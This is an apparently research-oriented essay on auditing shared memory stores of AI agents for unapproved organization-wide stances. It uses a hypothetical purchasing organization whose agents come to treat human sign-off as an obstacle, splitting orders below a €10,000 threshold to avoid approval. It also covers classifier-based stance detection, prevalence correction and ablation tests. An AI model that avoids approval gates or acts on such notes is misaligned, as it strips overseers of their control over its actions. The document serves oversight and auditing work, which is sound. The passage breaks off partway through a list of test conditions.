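# Detecting organization-wide stances in the shared memory of AI agents

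## What a shared memory store is and what counts as an organization-wide stance

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop and supplies with tools, so that it can search files, send messages or place orders as well as produce text. Each run, or session, normally starts without anything the agent worked out in earlier sessions. A memory store is text or data that outlasts the session and that later sessions can read. A store is shared if several agents use it, and a single entry in it, whatever its format, is called a note. Several software companies released shared stores in 2026, promising that agents would not have to rediscover what another agent had already found.

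A shared store can also unintentionally spread a stance that nobody approved and no single note states, for example that speed matters more than human sign-off. To detect this, an auditor has to read many notes, run agents with and without them, compare teams, and follow the store over time. Most published experiments address only one of these tasks, and they tend to study a single agent with its own memory or a single user's preferences. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions about a whole organization therefore has to combine results from different experiments, and some of the inferences this requires are weak.

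### The memory cycle

*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a working cycle in unusual detail. Copilot is GitHub's family of coding agents. One writes code, another reviews it, and a third works in the developer's terminal. They all use the same notes about a given repository (the folder that holds one project's code).

The cycle starts when an agent writes a note. A Copilot agent does this by calling a tool when it comes across something likely to matter for later tasks. In GitHub's sample, an agent reviewing code has noticed the same version number in three files. Its note has a subject, a fact (the three numbers must match), citations that point to the three lines, and a reason for remembering it. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, define a write more abstractly:

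$$w_i = (a_i, c_i, s_i, t_i, p_i)$$

Here $a_i$ is the agent that wrote the note, $c_i$ the note's content, $s_i$ its scope (who may see it), $t_i$ its place in time and $p_i$ its provenance (the record of where it came from). An auditor will want all five, but Margalit and colleagues consider provenance weak in most earlier memory systems.

Next the system stores the note, either as it stands or after rewriting it. Some systems rewrite in bulk. Anthropic introduced a scheduled process called "dreaming" (*New in Claude Managed Agents*, 2026), which reviews past sessions and memory stores, extracts patterns and reorganizes the notes. Anthropic says these patterns can include "preferences shared across a team". An unapproved stance can probably form most easily during rewriting, because the process can turn forty scattered remarks into one general sentence that no working agent wrote. *Remembering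 More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the damage this can do. A summarizer read two emails, one granting an employee £15,000 in severance and the other granting a colleague £25,000, and condensed them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. Neither email supported that figure, and no attacker had touched the memory.

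Retrieval is the step that selects which notes the system places before an agent for a given task. At the start of a session, Copilot adds the most recent notes for that repository to the prompt. Other systems search by meaning. *Memory*, from the agent toolkit Strands Agents, distinguishes recall, where the agent searches the store through a tool, from injection, where the software adds relevant notes to the prompt before the model runs. With injection, an agent can act on a note it never searched for.

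Then the agent acts, and it may write its own conclusions back to the store, where later agents read them. This step is called write-back. Before using a note, a Copilot agent checks the cited lines of code. The prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version if the code contradicts the note, and to store the note again if the code supports it and it proves useful. Storing a note again refreshes its timestamp. Since retrieval is based on recency, agents keep retrieving the notes they find useful.

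This is a sensible arrangement for facts about code. GitHub planted false notes in test repositories and reported that agents caught and corrected them in every test case. But those notes contradicted the code, so the agents could check them against it. A note such as "Approvals slow everything down" cites no line of code that could refute it, and an agent trying to finish quickly may well find it useful.

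### Files, vector databases and summaries

The simplest form of shared memory store is a set of files. In the system described in Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the store appears as a directory in the agent's workspace, and a short message in the prompt gives its location. The agent reads and edits these files with the same tools it uses for any others. By default, agents can both read and write, and changes sync across all sessions that share the store, which can hold up to 10,000 notes. People can open the files, which makes this form the easiest to audit. But the files also accumulate clutter. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), describes how one file gradually collects current guidance, old decisions and speculative conclusions, until the file is hard to trust, even though it is easy to read.

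A vector database instead converts each note into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then returns the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the query. MemClaw, a service that Margalit and colleagues built and tested themselves, searches this way and returns at most 20 notes at a time. What is in the store can therefore differ from what reaches an agent's prompt. In one of their tests, 4 of 28 searches failed to return a note that the agent was allowed to see, while 72 of 164 searches by agents outside a note's scope did return it. A second experiment in the same paper, with 80 searches by outside agents, found no leaks, so the rate depends on the set-up. Both kinds of error matter for an audit, because one team may never see a note in the common store and another may act on notes meant for someone else.

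The last main form is the running summary, in which the system repeatedly replaces older material with a shorter version. AAIF points out that a mistaken conclusion can survive in such a summary after the material supporting it is no longer visible. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) treats repeated summarizing as the main cause of "semantic drift", the gradual departure of stored knowledge from the truth, and gives the example of a preference whose intensity changes as the system repeatedly condenses it. An auditor who reads only the latest summary cannot tell how its content changed over time.

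Real products mix these forms, and they differ in how widely they share notes by default. When Claude Tag, an Anthropic assistant that works in a company's chat channels, saves something in a public channel, it automatically shares it across the whole workspace, according to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*. Tencent's Team Memory keeps new material private until somebody shares it, according to Kerner (2026) in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*. Kerner also found nothing in Tencent's documentation about how to correct a wrong note once other agents have read and reused it.

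### Stances, facts, instructions and preferences

In a hypothetical example, a purchasing organization runs 60 agents in four teams of fifteen. One team finds suppliers, one negotiates contracts, one places orders and one checks invoices. All 60 agents read from and write to a single store of 5,000 notes. The organization's purchasing policy requires a named manager to sign off any order above €10,000. An auditor suspects that the agents have come to treat human sign-off as an obstacle.

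Four notes from the store might look like this:

- A fact: "Sign-off on orders above €10,000 took four working days on average in March."
- An instruction: "Send the toner order to Hallam Supplies by Friday."
- One user's preference: "Ms Okafor wants her updates in one line and hates waiting for them."
- A note that expresses a stance: "Split the order in two so neither half needed sign-off. Worth doing whenever approval looks slow."

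The auditor can check the fact against the organization's records. The instruction no longer applies once the toner order is complete, and the preference should not affect an agent's work for anyone other than Ms Okafor. A stance is a consistent leaning in agents' choices across different tasks. The last note could influence choices across tasks because its second sentence extends the trick beyond the order that prompted it. An agent that never places orders could still apply the same idea, for example by wording a contract so that it just avoids needing legal review.

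These boundaries are less clear in practice. The note about four working days is true and harmless on its own. But if the store holds three hundred true notes about approval delays and none about the mistakes that approval caught, an agent that reads a sample of them will get a very slanted picture of what sign-off is for. An auditor who checks the notes one at a time will still pass them all. So although a single note can express a stance, the audit concerns the whole collection and what agents do with it.

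One user's preferences could also end up affecting other people's work. GitHub guards against this in Copilot by separating facts about a repository from a user's preferences, and its code-review agent applies only the facts. Other systems separate the two less carefully. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents professional tasks along with irrelevant memories of a user's private habits, such as impatience or a taste for risk. The memories shifted the agents' tool settings in all eight models tested. One of the shifts they looked for was the removal of approval gates. They also observed that memory software often removes the personal context from a preference and stores it as a general directive. Ms Okafor's impatience could enter the store as "avoid waiting", without her name. Dabas and colleagues tested one user's memories and no shared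 store, so it is an extrapolation, though seemingly not a large one, that her habit would then spread to everyone who uses the store.

An organization-wide stance is one that the store produces in agents across different teams and roles. If only the fifteen ordering agents avoid sign-off, the problem is limited to the ordering team and needs a different remedy.

### Approved and unapproved stances

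Many organizations want their agents to work quickly, and some deliberately waive sign-off for small purchases, so a preference for speed in the notes may be policy. The wording of the notes can't settle whether it is. Anyone in a Claude Tag channel can save or change that channel's notes, so a note that reads "We agreed to skip sign-off below €20,000" proves only that a person or agent saved it. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that traces each note to the agent and session it came from, which identifies the writer but doesn't show whether the writer had the authority to make that decision.

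Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ask who or what decides whether a candidate note becomes shared institutional memory. At one extreme, notes persist without any evaluation. At the other, a person or a formal process ratifies each one. In between, software applies human-written principles or automatic tests. They report that an automatic memory file in their system kept three false but plausible entries until an audit found them. They then marked the file as "unselected", and they warn that unselected memory can still influence behavior. They observed only one system, made no controlled comparison and give no error rate. Their observation still supports the right distinction for an auditor, between whether people have approved a note and what effects it has, because a note can have all its effects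 without approval.

Human review is also not quite the same as approval. Anthropic lets customers inspect the changes that dreaming proposes before they take effect. A reviewer who skims two hundred reorganized notes and accepts them has checked that nothing looks wrong, but probably hasn't decided on the organization's behalf that speed matters more than sign-off, especially if no single note contains that priority.

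The auditor therefore needs a written mandate kept outside the store. It must be a dated document that no agent can edit, issued by someone with the authority to issue it. In the example, this is the purchasing policy with its €10,000 rule. A copy inside the store is unreliable because an agent might have reworded it, and the auditor could then miss a departure from the original policy.

If the mandate authorizes the leaning, the stance is policy. If the mandate forbids the leaning or doesn't cover it, the stance is unapproved. Most unapproved stances are probably ones the mandate doesn't cover, since few policy writers anticipate the attitudes readers might take. Stances that the mandate only partly authorizes are harder to classify. Suppose the policy exempted orders below €500 from routine checks, and the agents extended the exemption to anything that resembles a routine order. The organization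 approved only the original exemption. Finding that a stance is unapproved means only that the organization has not approved it yet. The stance may still be a good idea, in which case the organization can adopt it.

### What an audit has to establish

An audit has to establish three separate claims. The first is that the stance is present in the store. In the purchasing organization, this means that an appreciable share of the 5,000 notes, individually or together, present sign-off as an obstacle. Nobody will read 5,000 notes with equal care, so auditors rely heavily on a classifier to flag them. Classifiers make mistakes, so the share flagged can differ from the true share.

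The second claim is that the store changes conduct. This needs its own evidence because stored text can have no effect on what agents do. *DriftGuard* (2026), a method for estimating what a single memory does to an agent's next action, measures conduct by comparing which tool the agent picks, what values it gives that tool and how it structures the steps. It then checks separately whether the difference affected security or the success of the task. For a purchasing agent, the auditor would compare whether it requests sign-off, what order value it enters, and whether any request comes before or after it commits to the supplier. To attribute a difference to the store, the auditor has to run the same agents on the same tasks without it. All 60 agents may run on the same underlying model, and if that model tends to avoid delays, they would skip approvals even with an empty store.

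The third claim is that the change is shared. An average over 60 agents can hide the fact that one team shifted a lot and the other three didn't shift at all, so the auditor has to look at each team and role separately. A shared store may still affect teams differently, because the invoice team and the ordering team may retrieve quite different notes from it.

The first two claims can come apart in both directions:

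| | Conduct shifts when agents use the store | Conduct does not shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Stance visible in the notes** | The notes are the likely cause. The auditor still has to check the mandate, test whether these notes produce the shift, and see how many teams it reaches. | The text may be inert. Retrieval may never select these notes, other instructions may outweigh them, or the test tasks may be too easy to reveal an effect. |
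| **Stance not visible in the notes** | The stance may lie in the selection of individually harmless notes, or in content that an ordinary reader cannot find. Something other than a stance may also be at work. | The audit has found no stance, within the limits of its reading and its test tasks. |

People may close cases in the top right cell too early. A change in the retrieval rule, or a new model that gives notes more weight, could suddenly make dormant text affect what agents do. The bottom left cell is the hardest to interpret, because conduct has changed but the notes show no obvious stance. The cause may be the amount of memory rather than a hidden stance. Al-Tawaha and colleagues, in their work on agents that keep notes in files, suggest that the safety instructions in the prompt have less effect as memory grows. The volume of notes alone could then make agents skip sign-off, whatever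 the notes were about. The auditor therefore also needs a neutral-memory control, in which agents get notes of similar length and form that do not carry the suspected stance.

All this requires fairly extensive access. The auditor of the purchasing organization has a full copy of the 5,000 notes, with dates and the identity of each writing agent. The auditor also has retrieval logs showing which notes each agent received for each task, and a test environment in which any of the 60 agents can run again with any store the auditor chooses, without placing real orders. Current products provide some of this access. Repository owners can review and delete Copilot's notes, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026). Anthropic's file-based stores provide more. Customers can export the notes, see the agent's reads and writes in the session's event record,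 and attach a store in read-only mode so that a test run doesn't change it. But Anthropic keeps every version of a note for only 30 days. After that, it guarantees only the recent versions of notes that still exist, so an auditor who starts in October can't count on seeing the store as it was in June unless someone exported it at the time.

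## Classifying the stored notes

To find out how many of the purchasing organization's 5,000 notes present human sign-off as an obstacle, the auditor writes a definition of the stance, has people label a random sample of notes, uses a language model to classify every note, and estimates the model's error rate from the human labels. The accuracy figures below are only a rough guide because they come from news reports, political texts, debate material and similar sources, not from agents' memory notes.

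An organization's existing safety classifier may miss notes that promote a stance. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) found that notes written like ordinary policy changed agents' conduct, while classifiers trained on harmful content passed most or all of them. "Approvals slow everything down" contains no attack, insult or dangerous information for a harm classifier to flag. A stance classifier instead decides whether a text leans towards one side of a given matter. Ahad and colleagues did not test one, so we don't know how well it would have done on their notes.

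### Writing the codebook

A codebook is the set of written rules that coders follow when they sort texts into categories. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), a paper on coding political events, treats these rules as a measuring instrument: they define each category and fix the boundaries between labels. A codebook for the purchasing organization might have three categories:

- Against sign-off: the note recommends avoiding or postponing sign-off, or presents it as a cost without a purpose, and the point extends beyond a single order.
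- For sign-off: the note recommends seeking it or gives a reason for having it.
- Neither: the note doesn't mention sign-off, or mentions it without leaning.

Most of the work is in classifying borderline cases. "Sign-off took four working days on average in March" belongs under "neither", but "Sign-off took four days again, so get the supplier committed first" belongs under "against". The codebook also has to cover notes that only record one manager's complaint about approvals, because two sensible people could easily label them differently.

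Coders often share conventions that they never write down. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a codebook for classifying how politicians claim credit or shift blame in statements about European Council summits. They compare agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The original coders reached 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. Like the independent coders, a language model gets the text of the rules but none of the discussions.

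Better-worded rules can close much of this gap. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 2026) rewrote the rules for one task with clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among their three human coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and agreement between several recent models and the humans reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

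When the model and a human label disagree, Tai and Li recommend finding the cause before changing the wording. For each common type of disagreement, somebody reads five to ten of the affected texts and checks them against the written rule. If the rule clearly supports the human label, the model made an error. If it clearly supports the model, or if near-identical texts carry different human labels, the human labels need rechecking. Only an incomplete or contradictory rule justifies rewriting the codebook, and a case that needs a new decision about what the concept means has to go back to whoever defined it.

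Tai and Li found a contradiction in the summit codebook. One clause classified statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as purely descriptive, while another allowed credit claims to cover future actions. The purchasing codebook could easily have the same flaw, because "agents should agree terms before requesting sign-off" states a procedure and also expresses a leaning.

Tai and Li then tested their revisions on texts they had not used in the diagnosis. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision (the share of texts given a label that should have it) and recall (the share of texts that should have a label that are given it). In a second codebook, on political violence in Pakistan, clearer rules for the catch-all category and one neighboring category raised the catch-all's F1 from 0.429 to 0.535. But a revision based on one model's errors raised that model's F1 on the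 targeted summit category by 0.044 and lowered another model's by 0.029. An auditor who changes the classifier's underlying model therefore has to measure its errors again. A higher F1 means only that the model reproduces the labels better, and it isn't evidence that the auditor has defined the stance correctly.

### Labeling a random sample

At least two people should label the sample independently, using the same codebook and without seeing the model's answers. Suppose they label a random 500 of the 5,000 notes and, after settling their disagreements, find that 20 express the stance against sign-off. From here on, notes labeled "for" and "neither" both count as not expressing that stance.

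Raw agreement between coders is a poor measure of reliability when the stance is rare. Two people who mark almost everything "neither" will agree nearly all the time, even if they disagree about most of the notes that express the stance. In four of the 14 tasks that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, and alpha was below 0.45 even though the coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts.

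Some notes will remain ambiguous however carefully the auditor writes the rules. Nakamura and colleagues found that labels from 13 models differed far more on texts that human coders also labeled differently. An auditor can therefore run several models over the store and send people the notes that receive different labels. For notes that remain ambiguous, Nakamura and colleagues propose calculating bounds by counting them all as negative, then all as positive. If 15 of the 500 notes are ambiguous, in addition to the 20 that clearly express the stance, the stance makes up between 4% and 7% of the sample. That range is wide for such a small share, but picking one reading for each of the 15 would hide the uncertainty. The example below assumes that the coders settled every case.

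### How accurately language models detect stance

Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) report the strongest recent result in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. They trained a fairly small language model (355 million parameters) on 1,898 documents about 42 controversial topics, and always tested it on topics left out of training. It sorted documents into "pro", "con" and "neutral" with a macro-F1 (the average of the three categories' F1 scores) of 0.889. It was best at recognizing neutral documents, with an F1 of 0.973, and most of its errors confused pro with con.

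This may be less useful than it seems for an audit, where nearly all notes are neutral. The neutral documents came from Wikipedia, and their style alone may have identified them as neutral. Style would help less with an agent's notes, because its neutral notes look much like its slanted ones.

The results in *StanceEval 2026* (2026), a shared task in which teams compete on the same stance data, are less encouraging. On one track, the organizers' best baseline model had an F1 of 0.7475 averaged over "favor" and "against", but only 0.6101 when the average included texts with no stance. This implies an F1 of about 0.34 on the no-stance texts. Competitors may well have done better than this baseline, but telling stance from no stance matters most when perhaps 96% of notes have no stance.

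The wording of the target also matters. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) tested models on conversations about targets that were not in their training examples. All the methods did better when the target was a noun phrase than when it was a full claim, so it would be worth trying "human sign-off" as the target before "human sign-off is an obstacle". The best macro-F1 was only 43.81%, but the models included GPT-3.5, so that score is probably out of date. Models do better in other settings. *Finding Common Ground* (2025) reports that three language models beat the earlier best accuracy of 0.849 on a standard set of claims for and against debate topics.

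Comparisons with human coders also give mixed results. For 150 sentences of news about the Russo-Ukrainian war, *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between two people, but only 0.62 and 0.58 between the model and each of them. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), three people and three models rated the stance of 200 open-ended texts. Ratings correlated at 0.77 among the people and 0.79 among the models. However, the models may all make the same mistake, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

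Across their 14 political science tasks, Nakamura and colleagues found that agreement with human coders depended more on the task than on which recent model was used. In the seven tasks where the humans agreed more with each other, their agreement averaged 0.61, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, human agreement averaged 0.28 and those models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The coders had no training or practice round, so a well-trained team would probably set a higher standard. An auditor can't assume that a classifier's published accuracy holds for purchasing notes.

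### Correcting the flagged share

Suppose the classifier flags 400 of the 5,000 notes, or 8%. Some of those flags are false alarms, and the classifier has missed some notes that express the stance. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of notes expressing the stance that the classifier flags. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of all other notes that it leaves unflagged. In the labeled sample, the classifier flagged 16 of the 20 notes that express the stance and left 456 of the other 480 unflagged, so $Se = 0.80$ and $Sp = 0.95$.

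Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this kind of error in 1978, for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies the same algebra to language models that label texts. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the true share of notes that express the stance, and $p$ the share that the classifier flags. The flagged notes consist of stance notes that the classifier caught and other notes that it flagged by mistake:

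$$p = Se \cdot \pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

Collecting the terms in $\pi$ gives

$$p = (Se + Sp - 1)\,\pi + (1 - Sp)$$

and solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

For the purchasing store, this is $(0.08 + 0.95 - 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.03/0.75 = 0.04$. The estimated prevalence is 4%, half the flagged share. In whole notes:

| | Expresses the stance | Does not express it | Total |
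|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| **Not flagged** | 40 | 4,560 | 4,600 |
| **Total** | 200 | 4,800 | 5,000 |

Only 160 of the 400 flagged notes are stance notes. Specificity is 95%, so 5% of ordinary notes are wrongly flagged. Because there are 24 ordinary notes for every stance note, these false alarms outnumber the stance notes correctly flagged.

If specificity is 0.92, the numerator becomes $0.08 + 0.92 - 1 = 0$ and the estimated prevalence is zero. A classifier with that specificity would flag 400 notes even in a store with no stance notes. In the labeled sample, a specificity of 0.95 means 24 false alarms among 480 notes, and 0.92 means about 38. A difference of about fourteen labels therefore changes the estimate from 200 stance notes to none.

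This makes a confidence interval essential. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected estimate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \pi^2\,\dfrac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}}{(Se + Sp - 1)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of notes the classifier labeled, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of human-labeled notes with and without the stance. With the recommended small-sample adjustment, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 1.1% to 7.1%, or from 56 to 355 notes. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for over three quarters of the variance, so more human labels on notes without the stance would narrow the interval most. The correction becomes unstable when its denominator, $Se + Sp - 1$, is small, which means the classifier is not much better than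 guessing (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026).

The 500 human labels alone, with 20 positives, also give an estimate of 4%, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 2.3% to 5.7%. This is narrower than the interval from the corrected classifier, even though the classifier labeled ten times as many notes. Lee and colleagues explain that the corrected estimate beats human labels alone only when the classifier is accurate enough and the prevalence is not too far from one half, which makes a rare stance an unfavorable case for the method. None of the seven language models they examined on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two answers is better, met the condition.

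An auditor can also combine both sources by taking the share in the hand-labeled sample and adjusting it for any difference between the flagged share in the sample and in the whole store. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes PPI++, a version of this method that sets the size of the adjustment to reduce variance. In the example, it would narrow the interval to about 1.5 percentage points on either side of 4%.

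The classifier is still worth running because the auditor can't tell from a prevalence figure which notes express the stance. After the classifier has flagged 400 notes, people can read them all in a day or two and identify roughly 160 stance notes, which the auditor can remove or replace in experiments. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the prevalence changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. With this correction, unlike with the more precise estimates, an auditor who tracks the flagged share over time can reuse the same human labels.

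Stance notes are so rare in a random sample that auditors may want to label more of the flagged notes, but they then have to weight the results. If they label 250 flagged and 250 unflagged notes, they would expect to find about 100 stance notes in the flagged group and 2 in the other. Without weighting, sensitivity would appear to be 98% (100 out of 102) and specificity about 62%. Both figures are badly wrong because each unflagged note in the sample represents 18.4 notes in the store, while each flagged one represents only 1.6. Weighting corrects both rates, but the estimate of how many stance notes the classifier missed then depends on about two notes.

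The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same for all the notes the auditor applies them to. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected a classifier's labels on 65,704 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews, using a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The labeled sample contained no pairs in which both items came from human reviewers, so the correction for those pairs relied on the assumption that the same error rates applied. In the purchasing organization, the classifier might well do worse on negotiation notes, which often discuss pressure and delay for reasons unrelated to sign-off. Error rates measured mostly on ordering notes would then give the wrong prevalence for the negotiating team.

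*Catching One in Five* (2026) examined language-model judges that look for defects in the work of customer-transaction agents, and found a sensitivity of only around 0.2. In one case, the judge flagged nothing. The paper concludes that when a judge is this insensitive, a flagged share near zero is almost no guide to the true prevalence. It also warns against mixing units, because its sensitivity figure counted patterns of error while the flagged share counted turns in a conversation. An auditor working with long files has to decide at the start whether to label files, paragraphs or sentences, and then use the same unit throughout.

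### Weighting notes by how often agents receive them

Agents act only on the notes they receive through retrieval, so even a perfect estimate of prevalence is the wrong final measure. If every ordering agent receives the 200 stance notes every morning, a prevalence of 4% greatly understates the problem.

The retrieval logs allow a better measure. Let $r_i$ be the number of times that retrieval delivered note $i$ to an agent during some period, and let $z_i$ be 1 if the note expresses the stance and 0 if it doesn't. The retrieval-weighted share is

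$$W = \frac{\sum_i r_i z_i}{\sum_i r_i}$$

Suppose the logs record 20,000 deliveries in a month. If agents received each of the 200 stance notes 30 times on average, those notes account for 6,000 deliveries, and $W$ is 30%. If agents received all 200 notes combined 100 times, $W$ is 0.5%. The prevalence is 4% in both cases.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues show how much the two measures can differ. They added true but one-sided documents to a knowledge base of 51,898 documents and had a language model answer 210 controversial questions, using five retrieved documents each time. They scored each answer +1 if it supported the "pro" side, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. In the condition with the most added documents, they added seven "pro" documents per topic, 294 in all. These made up less than 0.6% of the knowledge base but an average of 18.9% of the pro-and-con material on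 each topic. The average score was +0.373. Then, without changing the knowledge base, they changed which five documents the model received, aiming for two on each side and one neutral. The score fell to +0.153, although an auditor counting documents in the store would have found the same share of added documents in both conditions.

The weighting matters more in some systems than in others. If every agent loads the same complete file at the start of each session, all notes have equal weight and the simple share is good enough. GitHub's Copilot retrieves the most recent notes, so the weight goes to notes that agents have recently stored or refreshed.

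Weighting also increases the effect of individual mistakes. If the classifier mislabels a note that agents received 900 times, $W$ moves by 4.5 percentage points. It therefore makes sense for people to label the most frequently delivered notes themselves and leave the rest to the classifier. $W$ still measures only exposure, not whether the notes change what agents do.

### Searching for a stance nobody has named

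All of this assumes that the auditor already suspects a particular leaning. An organization may also want to know whether its store contains a leaning that nobody has thought to look for. One approach is to have a language model compare two bodies of text, describe how they differ, and test the description on texts it has not seen.

It makes sense to check that two sets of notes differ before describing how they differ. *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025) had a language model guess which of two groups each held-out document came from. The model was right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for always guessing the larger group. None of 10,000 random shuffles of the group labels produced as large an improvement, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If a model can't tell two sets of notes apart in a test like this, any description of how they differ is probably made up.

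Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, developed a full version of the method to compare a model before and after modification. They gave the original and modified models the same prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model typically read 20 pairs of responses and wrote one hypothesis about how they differed. A second language model then scored how well held-out responses fitted the hypothesis, without being told whether the original or modified model had written them. Pope and colleagues kept a hypothesis only if the scores separated the two models' responses in a statistical test, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested because some would otherwise pass by chance.

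In one check of the method, one copy of a model had hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. The method recovered the persona in every run, and on average 65% of the prompt groups on other topics led to a correct description. Another check used two models with little difference to find: a model and a version of it trained to forget Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses from prompts about personality and values passed the test. Writing and testing each hypothesis cost about nine US cents.

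That study did not compare memory notes, and an auditor who applies its method to them will have difficulty choosing what to compare the store with. Another organization's store would differ in many uninteresting ways. Pope and colleagues avoided this problem by using identical prompts. The nearest equivalent is to match notes by type of task, so that notes about orders in one store are compared with notes about orders in another. It may be more promising to compare the notes with the session records that agents wrote them from. If the records mention approvals catching mistakes and the notes don't, the difference comes from what the agents chose to keep.

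Rarity is a more serious problem. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method evaluates typical outputs and may miss rare ones. If 4% of notes express a stance, a batch of 20 contains fewer than one such note on average, so the model that writes hypotheses may never see a pattern. Testing a hypothesis about a rare stance is also hard. They measure separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen text from one group scores higher than one from the other, with ties counting half, so 0.5 means no separation. A perfect description of a stance that appears in 4% of one collection and none of the other would reach only 0.52. The weakest hypotheses that passed their test averaged about 0.57.

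In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) present a method that may work better on rare content. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of components, most of them inactive at any moment, so that each tends to correspond to a recognizable concept. The researchers had a model read each document, recorded which of about 61,500 labeled concepts became active, and looked for concepts that occurred together surprisingly often. In one test, they hid ten texts with conservative economic opinions in an academic tone among 990 unrelated ones, and their method found the link between economics and conservatism. A language model that read the collection in bulk found planted links only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts.

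This method needs no second collection, which is an advantage for an audit. It could show, for instance, that notes about approvals also tend to be about wasted time. But it produces a long list of pairs, and somebody has to decide which ones are interesting. Jiang and colleagues tested it with planted links in 1% of a collection, but they used ten texts written to share the same features, and agents' notes would be messier.

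A stance suggested by any of these methods is only a candidate. A description that passes Pope and colleagues' test helps a model tell two sets of texts apart, but it often combines several differences in tone, style and content. The auditor still has to write a codebook for the candidate stance and estimate how common the stance is in notes not used in the search.

### Leanings that no single note expresses

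Fact-checking the notes won't reveal a slanted selection. In Yang and colleagues' study, two people examined 252 of the 588 one-sided documents and, after settling disagreements, judged that all 252 made verifiable claims supported by their sources. The stance classifier could still label them because each document clearly argued for one side.

A store that holds three hundred true notes about approval delays is harder to classify. The codebook rightly puts every one of them under "neither", so even a classifier with perfect sensitivity and specificity would give a prevalence of zero. The Rogan–Gladen correction wouldn't change that estimate, because it adjusts only for classification errors.

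The auditor instead has to code whether the fact in each note that mentions sign-off makes it look burdensome or useful, which people or a classifier can do. The auditor can then compare the balance with the organization's own records. Suppose those records show that sign-off delayed 600 orders last year and stopped 90 faulty ones. The store has 300 notes on delays, one for every two delayed orders. At the same rate, it should have about 45 notes on faulty orders that a manager stopped, but it has none. This may have an innocent explanation, since a delay happens while the agent is waiting, but the agent may never learn why a manager rejected an order.

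An equal number of notes on each side is the wrong target for the purchasing policy. Yang and colleagues balanced their documents because their questions had no accepted answer. The policy does provide an answer, so a store with as many notes against the €10,000 rule as for it would depart from the policy.

Omissions leave no text for a classifier to flag. To find them, the auditor needs a list of what the store should contain, such as the reasons for the €10,000 rule, and has to check whether any note mentions each item. A classifier that reads notes one at a time can also miss what they imply together. "Orders below €10,000 go through at once", "Hallam Supplies accepts split invoices" and "Late orders cost us the March discount" are each unobjectionable, but an agent that receives all three has most of an argument for splitting orders. It might therefore be better to classify the bundles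 of notes that agents retrieved, and to have people label a sample of them. None of the studies discussed here tried this.

Finally, the procedure treats human labels as the truth. If a note influences agents through content that people can't see, whether or not someone hid it deliberately, the coders will mark the note "neither" and the classifier will probably agree. The measured sensitivity will then be higher than the true sensitivity.

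## Comparing agents with and without the memory store

Retrieval logs show which notes agents received, but agents can ignore them. To find out whether the notes change what agents do, the auditor gives the same agents the same tasks with different notes and compares the results. This comparison is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component, here the memory store, and measure what changes. Because the auditor measures what agents do, an ablation can also reveal the influence of notes that every human coder marked "neither".

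### Three conditions

Each task is a probe, a fixed test that can reveal a stance and whose results never go back into the store. For example, the auditor might ask an ordering agent to buy forty replacement pumps for €11,200 from a supplier whose quote expires that afternoon. The agent can ask the named manager for sign-off, which may take days, or place the order at once. The auditor decides in advance what counts as skipping sign-off, including splitting the order into two halves below €10,000, and can then classify each case from the order log without interpreting the agent's motives.

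Each probe runs in three conditions, with the same model, system prompt, tools and settings:

- No memory: the store is empty.
- Neutral memory: the agent gets comparable notes without the stance.
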